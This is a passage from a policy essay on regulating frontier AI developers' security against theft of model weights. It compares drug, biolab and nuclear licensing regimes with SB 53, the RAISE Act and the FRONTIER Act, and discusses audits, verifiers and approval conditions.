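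An application for a new drug lists the plants that will make it, including contractors' plants. Before deciding, the FDA inspects those plants or relies on recent evidence about them. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the agency to refuse approval if the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls are inadequate to preserve the drug's quality. Problems at a plant can therefore delay a drug that did well in every clinical trial. One plant may make several drugs, sometimes for several companies, so a single bad inspection can delay them all.

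Drug approval enforces a manufacturing duty that the law defines separately, so the FDA does not have to write a new standard into each approval. Under the same Act, a drug is "adulterated," and illegal to sell, if the manufacturer did not follow current good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. This duty applies even to a plant with no application pending. It also applies to many over-the-counter medicines, which companies can sell without individual approval if the products meet the FDA's standard conditions.

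Product approval is nevertheless a powerful way to enforce site rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs usually earn more than old ones, partly because of patents. Even a profitable company therefore depends on future approvals, which gives it a strong incentive to behave well in front of the regulator. The same incentive would probably work on frontier AI developers, whose older models quickly lose value.

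A product approval can impose a duty to screen staff, at least those who work on that product. A company that applies for drug approval must certify that it did not and will not use anyone the FDA has debarred, for example after a conviction connected with drug development, in any work on the application. To sign this honestly, the company has to check its staff and contractors.

Drug law deals with theft separately from quality. The FDA's manufacturing rules are mainly about quality, and they require staff to have suitable training and experience but don't test their loyalty. A factory that makes opioids also needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which covers the location and requires safeguards against theft. So even in an industry known for product approval, the government uses a site license to address theft by employees.

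For decades, makers of vaccines and other biological products needed one license for the product and another for the plant that made it. Congress replaced the two with a single license in 1997, but the FDA continued to inspect the plants. The number of licenses seems to matter less than whether a manufacturing standard exists and someone checks that plants meet it.

### How well do these regimes work?

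The laboratory program publishes the clearest figures. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and conducted 196 inspections. Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses; one lost item was later found, and the other eight reports came from record-keeping problems. Officials denied access to 18 people, compared with 8,902 active risk assessments, and suspended or revoked no registrations.

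These results could mean that the program works or that it misses thefts. A researcher could take a few cells from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* reported that USAMRIID, the Army's main biodefense laboratory, had found 9,220 unlogged samples, some of them decades old. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that counting vials creates a false sense of security. It recommended controlling access to the stocks and recording which agents are present and where.

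The anthrax letters of 2001 are the most serious suspected insider case. They infected 22 people, killing five, and did more than $1 billion in direct economic damage, according to the National Academies. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at USAMRIID, had sent them. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted expert who had worked at the laboratory for about two decades, and a criminal record check would not have stopped him.

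The government added the Tier 1 suitability rules in 2012, but it is doubtful that anyone can reliably predict such an attack. The Scientist reported that a federal biosecurity advisory board had found no evidence that proposed screening techniques would identify future wrongdoers. The case for limiting what any one person can take is therefore stronger than the case for more elaborate personality checks.

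The program's oversight has also been weak in places. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office found that it "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight," The Scientist reported. One complaint was that the program lacked independence, because the agencies that run it have laboratories of their own. A government that inspected a developer's security while using its models could have a similar conflict of interest.

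Defense clearances have also failed to stop insiders. Edward Snowden worked at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii for the contractors Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton, partly as a systems administrator. He left in 2013 with a huge collection of classified files. Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, took secret material home for about two decades before his arrest in August 2016. The government had cleared both men and their employers. But contractors did not have to run insider threat programs until late 2016, so these cases are evidence about clearances and little evidence about the newer programs.

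Snowden copied the files from a government agency's network, which his employer did not control. Any system that inspects a contractor's own offices can miss thefts like this. The same problem arises when cloud companies run AI developers' models.

The best-known US case of insider sabotage in nuclear power dates from 1979, when two trainee operators poured caustic soda over fresh fuel at the Surry plant in Virginia. The absence of a more famous case since then is mildly encouraging, but the industry has changed its security so much that nobody can credit any single rule.

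Nuclear security oversight is getting lighter. In April 2026, the commission approved changes that will roughly halve the resources used for security inspections. Its proposed rule would lengthen the interval between audits from 24 to 36 months for a plant's access program and from 12 to 24 months for contractors' programs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed January 12, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule.

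The commission estimates that the whole proposal, including changes to drug testing and fatigue rules, would save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Industry and the commission together would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, or about half a million dollars for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. The full cost of protecting a plant is much higher than these savings.

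Some of the cuts are based on experience. The commission would drop repeat credit checks because it found that they add little once someone has access, and that updated criminal records and observation of behavior are more useful. This finding is relevant to AI companies deciding what continuous vetting should cover, although a thief recruited by a foreign state might have no criminal record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken security to save money.

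Drug regulators can penalize a site, but they often do so slowly. In 2005, a former employee of the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy told the FDA that the company had falsified data. In 2008, the agency blocked imports of more than 30 generic drugs from two of its plants. The next year, it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of those plants. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million. The sanctions affected a whole range of products, but only after the company had sold drugs from the plants for years.

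Stopping production at a site can also hurt the public. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious problems at an Indian plant that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cancer drug. The company halted production, and hospitals ran short in 2023. A regulator may hesitate to close a whole site if too many people depend on it. As more businesses come to rely on a few AI companies, regulators of those companies could face the same problem, and would also need penalties smaller than a shutdown.

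### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An inventory can reveal the theft of nuclear fuel or opioids because the stolen material is missing. Pathogens are more like model weights, because a thief can take a small sample and leave the original in the freezer. Weights are even easier to multiply, since copying a file takes no laboratory skill. Counting copies of the weights can still help a company find ones it has forgotten, but it cannot show that nobody has taken another.

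Physical security rules need some adapting before they can apply to model weights. A laboratory with Tier 1 agents must either ensure that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm or have barriers that delay an intruder until they arrive. A cap on outgoing data similarly delays the theft of weights, and the delay must be longer than the time needed to respond.

The boundary of the site is also harder to draw for an AI developer. A nuclear plant has a fence, and a laboratory's registration covers a room, a building or a group of buildings. But an administrator may be able to reach the weights from home, through a login system that also serves data centers in several states. A site license for one data center would not cover much of this access. The select agent rule's definition of access would help, because it depends on what people can reach, wherever they are.

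The nuclear commission's latest proposal would let owners start the full access program just before they load fuel into the reactor, instead of before the fuel arrives on site. The commission reasons that fresh fuel becomes riskier only when loading begins, but model weights have no comparable safe period between training and launch.

The FDA needs to know a factory's condition to judge a drug, because a dirty or carelessly run factory can make the drug impure. Theft does not alter a model, which weakens the analogy between drug approval and model approval. A regulator that judged only the model's behavior would have no reason to inspect the company's security. A law that used model approvals to prevent theft would therefore have to list protection of the weights as a separate ground for refusing approval.

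Drug plants also change slowly, making the same product by the same process for years. Companies need the FDA's approval before major manufacturing changes and report minor ones once a year. AI developers change their models, code and computer systems every week. The select agent rules require approval before any change to a registration, and would be unworkable at such a company if they covered every new server and staff member.

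Inspection reports on AI developers would also go out of date quickly. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to issue its final reports within 30 business days and met that target for 88% of the 164 reports it issued in 2025. Six weeks is reasonable for a laboratory, but an AI developer might have moved a model to a different cluster by then. When the program's inspectors find a significant problem that compromises safety or security, the program shares it immediately, and an AI inspectorate would have to do the same.

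Rapid change is a bigger obstacle to approving models than to supervising a company's security. A rule that employees lose access the day they leave can stay in force while the company trains ten models. The nuclear approach seems suitable for supervising security, because the regulator approves the main plan and inspectors check the procedures as they change.

Carpenter and Ezell draw a similar distinction in their list of conditions for drug approval. Regulators can identify each drug and have established ways to measure its risks, and a company can hardly develop and sell one in secret. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. It better fits another of their conditions, that the industry has few firms, which may make approval easier to run. A security inspector mainly needs to know which companies hold dangerous models and who can access them,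 and can start work before anyone agrees where one model ends and the next begins.

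## What do laws aimed at the developer require, and who checks?

An inspector who works from a list of companies needs a law that gives those companies duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for such duties partly on security grounds. They describe a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build strong models. Another developer vets its new hires poorly, and someone sabotages its safety systems. A third secretly abolishes an internal safeguard against such failures. They think rules about how a developer handles its models would address none of these problems.

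They also argue that one failure can spread through a company. An insider who secretly controls the process for detecting dangerous behavior in models could corrupt the results for every model tested. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might contain the information needed to make a biological weapon but have little ability to act, while the other is a capable agent that lacks this information. The risk then depends partly on how the company separates the two and who can use both, which a review of either model alone could miss.

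The argument works best for algorithms. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law defining which algorithms a company must protect might itself give away secrets. A general duty to protect valuable methods avoids this. The argument is weaker for staff vetting, which the model-triggered duties in California's vetoed SB 1047 could have covered.

### Small firms and vague duties

A spending threshold can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier. They also concede that they have no very good answer for those firms. If such firms are few, a second set of company rules might cover them.

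The gap matters for theft because thieves can choose their target. If the leading companies guard their best models at SL4 and a startup later trains an equally capable model for a twentieth of the cost, a thief who wants that capability would go to the startup. A lower threshold would cover the startup, but also dozens of firms whose models are not worth stealing. Lawmakers could instead cover any company whose model shows a dangerous ability in tests, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give companies a reason not to test for such abilities.

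Duties on a whole company can also be vague. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could regularly disclose any "major new capabilities" in its models, which avoids defining a new model but requires someone to define "major." They argue that this kind of difficulty is inherent in the subject, whereas lawmakers create the problem of deciding where one model ends and another begins.

That answer is fair for disclosure but less satisfying for security. An engineer cannot build to a duty of care like the one in the Senate draft that Stan described, and a court might not interpret it until after a theft. Lawmakers can make a company-wide duty much more precise by naming the attackers the company must stop, as RAND's levels do. None of the US laws aimed at developers does this.

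### What the security clauses cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. AEI describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Representative Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, but the July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows in detail how a federal law could handle security.

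The table compares FRONTIER with the California and New York laws. New York amended its act to follow California's wording closely. The Illinois law is similar to both, and its main addition is an outside audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a safety framework | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers of about the same size | Developers of such models with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
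| Which weights the security clause covers | Unreleased | Unreleased | Nonpublic |
| Does the clause name insiders? | Yes, as "internal" parties | Yes | No |
| Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for a reportable incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day |

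FRONTIER describes the weights more clearly than California does. California's term "unreleased," which the EU code also uses, might not cover a closed model that is already on sale, even though its weights remain nonpublic.

California's clause covers unauthorized modification or transfer of weights "by internal or external parties." FRONTIER has almost the same clause without those five words. It still covers insiders, because an employee who copies weights to a personal drive makes an unauthorized transfer. But the omission makes it easier for a company to write about firewalls and leave out its staff. None of these clauses mentions background checks, contractors or the number of administrators.

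The security clauses also leave out algorithms, since they protect only weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan's first example was a stolen training secret, and protecting such secrets is one of the best reasons to regulate the company. None of the clauses would have covered Ding's theft of Google's chip documents.

FRONTIER does follow the company-wide approach in requiring a large developer to write one framework that applies to each of its frontier models. The developer can set stricter rules for its best model, but it cannot leave out a model because nobody outside the company has seen it. In the opening case, the framework would have covered both the stolen model and the one the regulator approved. California's framework duty also covers all of a large developer's frontier models.

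FRONTIER may not cover models that are still being trained. It defines a frontier model as one that somebody has made available or used in commerce and that "was trained" with enough computing power. A company could argue that a half-finished model doesn't yet qualify, although its checkpoints may already be worth stealing. A clause covering checkpoints from the start of a large training run would close this gap.

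### Who drops out of coverage?

FRONTIER divides developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, must report incidents. Only "large" developers need a framework and a yearly audit. "Very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, also need a licensed outside verifier.

Under the revenue test in both FRONTIER and California's law, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on research but sells nothing would not count as large and would not need a framework, even though its weights could be among the most valuable in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger ignores revenue and would cover such a laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

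A company that stopped spending would also leave the large tier within three years, but would still have to report a theft because it "has trained" a frontier model. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they would need a new law to cover a dangerous startup that spends little.

Companies might try to avoid the thresholds by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through this, and FRONTIER makes it harder by counting affiliated companies' revenue and spending together.

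Large developers would also have to register, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. This resembles a company license, except that the statement covers only names, addresses, contacts and owners, and officials have no express power to refuse it because a developer's security is poor.

### Describing a practice and meeting a level

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a description of its approach to securing its model weights and then comply with it. The law sets no minimum standard for that approach, so the state can fine a developer for failing to follow it but not for choosing a weak one.

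Suppose one company promises only password protection and regular software updates, and delivers both. Another promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, but an engineer makes a copy alone. Only the second company has violated its framework, although its weights are probably much safer, so lawyers who notice this will advise their clients to promise less.

The chapter on security risk management in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is only about two pages long. That brevity may be sensible, because thieves can read the document too, but it gives outsiders little to check.

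SB 53 also lets companies weaken their promises. If it had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could still have changed its security standard to exclude employees with access to systems that process model weights. If the change was material, the company would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism might then have led the company to reconsider, but the law would not have required it to.

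FRONTIER would also have each company describe its practices, but it could go further. Officials would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and these must address cybersecurity. The bill's wording seems to let officials require every framework to provide protection equal to SL3, or merely to include a chapter on staff access. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

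The second way applies only to very large developers. Their verifiers must judge whether the framework and the company's practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This tests results, but it is a poor test for theft. In an invented example, a model brings benefits worth $50 billion, and there is a 4% chance that a thief takes it and causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, so the model passes. Better access controls costing $100 million would cut the chance to 1% and save $30 billion in expected damage. The company could pass without them, because the test only compares total benefits with total risk and therefore allows more theft risk for more useful models.

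### Reporting a theft before anyone is hurt

Under California's definition, unauthorized access to weights or their removal is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company in the opening case would therefore not have to tell the state that an administrator had stolen its best model. It might have to report years later if somebody used the model in an attack and the attack could be traced to the stolen copy.

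FRONTIER removes the condition about harm and requires a developer to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone has accessed, changed or taken its weights without permission. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Early reports let officials warn other companies that use the same supplier or login software, and may help investigators find the thief before the copy spreads.

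An engineer who opens a weights file the day after their permission expires has gained unauthorized access, and the company must report it because the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness. Officials must review every company report, so they could receive hundreds of these and overlook a serious one. A short form for minor cases would help, and officials could create one because the bill lets them set the format.

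But the theft clause would not have applied to the contractors who used Anthropic's restricted models, because they used them through an interface and never accessed the weights. It also would not have covered the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

A company can only report what it detects, and heavy penalties for late reporting might discourage it from looking closely, since the 72 hours begin when it learns enough to believe an incident has occurred. Outside checks are therefore needed in addition to a reporting duty.

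The theft itself does not violate any of these laws. If the company followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe no penalty. If it reported 30 days late, the maximum penalty under FRONTIER would be $30 million, because each day counts separately. In California, the maximum for a late report of an incident that the law does cover would be $1 million if a court treated it as one violation, or about two hours of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

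### Auditors, licensed verifiers and examiners

California and New York rely mainly on published documents, incident reports and lawsuits by the state attorney general. New York adds an oversight office inside its financial regulator. Relying on documents is a weakness, according to Brundage (2026), because outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) points out that how California carries out its law will also matter elsewhere.

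Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, which gives companies time to build up the records an auditor will need.

FRONTIER would require yearly compliance audits nationally. The auditor would check whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework and assess its internal controls, including whether the executives in charge have enough authority. The company would have to give the auditor access to the necessary records, staff and systems. Neither side would be allowed a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

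FRONTIER requires licensed verifiers to judge whether a very large developer's framework is any good, which a compliance auditor doesn't have to do. The verifiers report at least every six months. The government would approve a verifier's methods before licensing it. It would have to revoke the license if models the verifier approved turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems, even though the developer pays it.

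The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill does not directly fine a company that refuses a fix, although officials could make some fixes mandatory by regulation. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary's powers do not expressly cover storage, so an order might leave the weights on a badly guarded server, but the Secretary could require better security before lifting the order.

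Anthropic had been circulating a lighter version in Congress, a draft bill that Politico published in October 2026. Under it, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Poor staff vetting would seldom meet that test, since it can go on for years before anyone exploits it. Without licenses, officials would also lose a simple way to remove an evaluator that approves everything.

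*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, instead proposes putting federal examiners inside the companies, citing bank and nuclear supervision as precedents. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, and would check whether the safeguards fit each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Federal agencies would first publish a hazard scale that sets the safeguards required at each level. The proposal would correct the main weakness of the state laws, because the government rather than the company would decide how much security is enough.

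The paper is less clear about what happens when an examiner finds a serious weakness. It discusses penalties under a heading about defense AI, and it proposes civil liability for companies that hide risks, ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. A developer that admitted to having too many administrators might face no stated penalty.

Embedded outsiders don't have to be government employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends independent assessors with access similar to an employee's, who would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would start by assessing how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls apply to those agents, and whether its models are aligned. An assessor who studies agents' permissions will learn much about the company's access controls, but human staff need the same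 attention.

More frequent checks shorten the time a failure can last. If a control stops working at a random moment, the next check is on average six months away with annual audits, three months away with checks every six months, and about six weeks away with quarterly checks. Ding's copying lasted about eleven months, so it might have fallen entirely between two annual audits.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators, while FRONTIER and the MONITOR Act rely on independent organizations. Government evaluators don't depend on a company for their next contract, but few people in government have the right skills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

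Private evaluators need protection from the companies they examine. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with those companies. The second condition could exclude many cybersecurity firms, because AI developers buy a lot of security services.

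### What can an auditor test?

Auditors can most easily start with records, for example by comparing the list of former employees with the list of active accounts, or the log of weight copies with the approvals for them. Many auditors examine only a sample, which can miss rare failures. If 2% of former employees still have working accounts, a random sample of 25 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Since both lists are digital, the auditor should usually compare every name.

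But a careless or dishonest administrator may be able to change the records. The auditor therefore needs copies of them from a system that the administrator does not control, or at least a test of whether changes leave a trace. The auditor could ask the company to copy a dummy weights file and check that the log records the copying.

Simulated attacks test whether controls work in practice. In an insider test, the attackers start with an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the weights. Failed attacks are weak evidence of good security. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, so ten failures cannot confidently rule out a success rate of about one in four. Ten attempts by the same team are even weaker evidence, because the team may overlook the same route each time.

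Staff interviews can reveal habits that leave no record. An auditor might ask engineers what they do when the second approver is asleep, or which rules people ignore before a launch. If three people independently describe the same shortcut, the auditor can look for it in the logs. People speak more freely when their manager and the company's lawyers are not in the room, and when the report does not identify them.

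FRONTIER gives auditors enough access to do all of this but does not require them to do it. If a framework does not mention simulated attacks, a compliance auditor can complete the audit without one. Officials could fix this by including simulated attacks in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

Audits of the developer can also miss the companies that host its models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, deployers, users and companies that run models for others to secure the systems they control. This division makes sense because a developer's auditor may have no right to interview a cloud company's administrators. Each company would then be responsible for its own staff, but someone would still have to check the connections between the companies.

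### Keeping the findings secret

A good security audit produces a list of ways to steal the weights. FRONTIER therefore lets a developer restrict compliance auditors' notes and copies and require them to work on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable, but a company could use them to make the work slow and shallow. An auditor who cannot keep notes may also struggle to defend a critical finding later.

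The developer would publish a redacted report and explain what kind of material it had removed and why. The bill is inconsistent about how much of a compliance audit officials see. Its audit clause gives them the redacted report, but its general clause on redactions requires the developer to send an unredacted copy to one official, the Under Secretary. The full version should go to at least one office that can order repairs, because a company has the best reason to redact the most serious weaknesses.

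The rules are clearer for licensed verifiers. The government gets the full report, which is exempt from public-records requests, and can ask for the supporting material. The verifier must keep the full report and its evidence for at least five years. A verifier that works for three leading developers would hold accounts of weaknesses at all three, so a single break-in could help a thief attack any of them. The bill does not expressly require the verifier to protect these records as strongly as the developers protect their weights, but officials could make that a condition of its license. A developer could also keep the most sensitive evidence in a sealed archive on its own premises, with the verifier controlling access.

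Officials could safely publish some results, such as how many serious findings a company had, how old the oldest one was, and how many it had fixed. Investors and customers could then see whether the company repairs its weaknesses, without thieves learning where those weaknesses are.

### What a clean certificate can miss

Suppose the company in the opening case has a framework that excludes senior administrators, as Anthropic's standard did in 2025. An auditor checks every promise in it, finds no violations and signs the certificate. The next week, an administrator steals the weights. The certificate was accurate, because the company had kept every promise in the framework.

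Readers could avoid being misled if the certificate named the attackers and accounts that the auditor had not tested. FRONTIER requires licensed verifiers to describe the limits of their assessments, but for compliance audits it requires only the method and the kind of information reviewed. Readers might therefore have to work out for themselves that nobody had tested the administrators.

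## Could a model approval be written to cover the whole firm?

A regulator could put a duty on the whole company into the approval of one model with a single sentence, such as "The applicant maintains an insider threat program covering everyone who can reach the weights of any model it holds." The 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office used similar wording, and drug companies already make promises about their staff when they apply for approval. It is harder to make such a condition bind at the right time and for the right models, with a penalty that the regulator would use.

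### Why release is a good time to ask

Before a launch, the developer needs the regulator's approval and usually has a date in mind. If a new model would earn $500 million a month (an invented figure), each day of delay would cost the company about $17 million, while the highest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company might well fix its staff vetting to avoid a week's delay.

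Carpenter and Ezell describe how testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other in drug regulation. Companies follow the agency's testing rules because they cannot get a decision without the results. A security regulator could likewise use its veto to make developers keep the logs and run the simulated attacks it wants to see.

The regulator also gets this leverage again with every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If each launched two models a year, the regulator would have ten applications a year and would see each company about every six months, twice as often as an annual auditor would.

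An approval also lets the regulator match the protection to the model's danger. Once it has the test results, it can ask for SL2 for one model and SL4 for another. It can also change its terms quickly. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a US agency that wants to amend a regulation normally has to publish a proposal and answer public comments, which takes from several months to several years. A regulator with clear authority to set conditions could put a better one in its next approval.

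These advantages help explain why licensing has attracted support. Carpenter and Ezell cite proposals from Microsoft, Jason Matheny, Stein and Dunlop, and the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Depending on the proposal, a company would need a license to develop a model, deploy it or run a large data center. Critics include Guha and colleagues, who found many limitations in licensing, and libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. Some libertarians would rely on existing tools such as lawsuits. Lawsuits are a weak defense against theft, because the harm may come years later from a copy that nobody can trace to the company that lost it.

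### Six months without a condition

Consider a developer training its first frontier model, under a law that requires approval before release.

| Month | What happens | What a thief could take | Approval conditions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts | Code and training methods | None |
| March | The first usable checkpoint exists | A working but unfinished model | None |
| July | The developer applies for approval | The finished model | None |
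| September | The regulator approves the release | The finished model | All |

From March to September, somebody could steal useful weights while no condition bound the developer. For the first four of those months, the regulator might not know the model existed.

The voluntary US process would barely shorten this gap, because its 30 days of early access would start in August for a September release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order includes insider-risk requirements, but these come with the early access, so they would take effect months after the first checkpoint.

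A regulator could refuse any application unless the developer shows, from logs it has kept, that it guarded the weights from the first checkpoint onward. A developer that expected this check in July would have to be ready by March, much as Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 before it had tested the model that needed it. This works well as an answer to the timing problem for companies that intend to apply, but it also gives them a reason to hide a theft. If staff discover in June that somebody copied the weights, reporting it could prevent the launch. To weaken that incentive, the regulator could promise that a prompt report would not by itself lead to a refusal.

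The approval of an older model may already bind an established developer to a firm-wide condition, which would protect the new checkpoints too. However, the regulator will have chosen that condition after testing the older model. If the older model needed SL2 and the new one needs SL4, the company could keep the new one at SL2 for six months without breaking any rule. The regulator could instead require protection suited to the most capable model the company holds. But it has not tested that model, so until July it would have to rely on the company's judgment of how dangerous the model is.

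In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models behind the summer 2026 cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, were still in development and testing. They blame inadequate company procedures, such as running experiments without monitoring them. Nobody stole weights, but a rule that applied only at release would have come too late here as well.

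### Models and companies that never apply

Some models never reach the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The developer has no customers and launches nothing, so it has no reason to apply for a release approval. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

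Lawmakers could require approval for internal use too, but they would have to say when such use begins. Researchers query checkpoints early to see how training is going, and some may soon use the unfinished model to write code. If the first query counted as use, the firm would have to apply while the model was still being trained, but if use began only when most of the staff had access, the model would be left uncovered for months.

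A model approval can also leave a gap after the model is retired. Suppose the developer sells its model for one year after the September approval and then keeps the weights for two more years for research. The weights are worth stealing for 42 months, counting from the first checkpoint, but the approval is in force for only 12 of them. The developer might also give up an approval early to escape an expensive condition. Under the EU code, by contrast, taking a model off the market does not end the duty to protect it.

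A company with no product is even harder to reach. It may live on investors' money for years while it trains models it hopes to sell later, and the regulator has no approval to withhold from it. The same is true of a company whose models fall below the law's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell outside California's SB 1047, which covered models mainly based on their training compute.

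### What can the regulator do when vetting lapses?

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. Once a drug is on the market, nothing its maker does will normally make it riskier, but a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight. Model weights are more like the financial product. A company that deserved its approval in September could stop rechecking its administrators in November and put every model at risk without changing any of them.

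If the regulator discovers this lapse and withdraws its approval of one model, customers lose that model, but its weights stay on the company's servers, where the same unchecked administrators can reach them. The withdrawal also doesn't make the company's other models safer or bring back any stolen copy. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. As a remedy for theft, such an order has the same limitation.

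The regulator could withdraw all the company's approvals, but it might hesitate because too many people depend on the products, as with the Indian cisplatin plant. The company would know this and might not believe the threat.

The effect on deterrence is easy to show with invented numbers. Good vetting costs the company $50 million a year, and the regulator has a 20% chance of noticing a lapse. Losing every approval would cost the company $10 billion, but it sees only a 1% chance that the regulator would go that far. The expected penalty for neglect is

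0.2 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $20 million,

so neglect is cheaper than vetting. Now suppose the regulator can impose a $500 million fine, and the company sees an 80% chance that it would. The expected penalty is

0.2 × 0.8 × $500 million = $80 million,

and vetting becomes the cheaper choice, although the fine is a twentieth of the size of the other penalty.

This result depends on how likely the company thinks total withdrawal is. If it put the chance above 2.5%, that threat would deter it too. Some companies may put it that high after the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but officials wrote that letter in response to what they saw as an urgent danger, and a lapse in vetting seldom looks urgent until somebody exploits it.

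A power to close a whole company is also open to abuse. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. An official could threaten to find fault with a company's background checks to get something unrelated from it. Any law granting such a power would need to limit it to a narrow list of grounds and give the company quick access to a court.

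The regulator could also take a middle course between withdrawing one approval and withdrawing all of them, by stopping the company from launching anything new until it fixes the problem. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals mainly for the US government, lists this as a possible remedy. The regulator would find this penalty easier to use because existing customers would keep their service, and a company racing competitors would feel it quickly.

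However, Anthropic's proposal would not clearly apply this penalty to poor security. The framework would require developers to maintain a security program that covers the whole development environment and is robust to insiders. But it would allow the agency to stop launches only for four kinds of violation:

- missing system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations
- an evaluator who is unqualified or not independent
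- an evaluator who had too little time or access
- a finding that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe

A company could neglect its vetting without committing any of the first three violations. An evaluator might count the risk of theft under the fourth, but the words "as deployed" suggest that it covers risks from customers' use. The agency could not act on other failures at its own discretion, because another proposed safeguard would limit it to the listed violations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for enforcement "with teeth," so the omission is surprising. Lawmakers could correct it by adding a fifth violation for failing to maintain the security program.

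If the regulator bans new launches but the company can still train, it will build up unreleased models, all within reach of administrators whom nobody is rechecking. The regulator should therefore be able to pause large training runs as well.

### Approval before training

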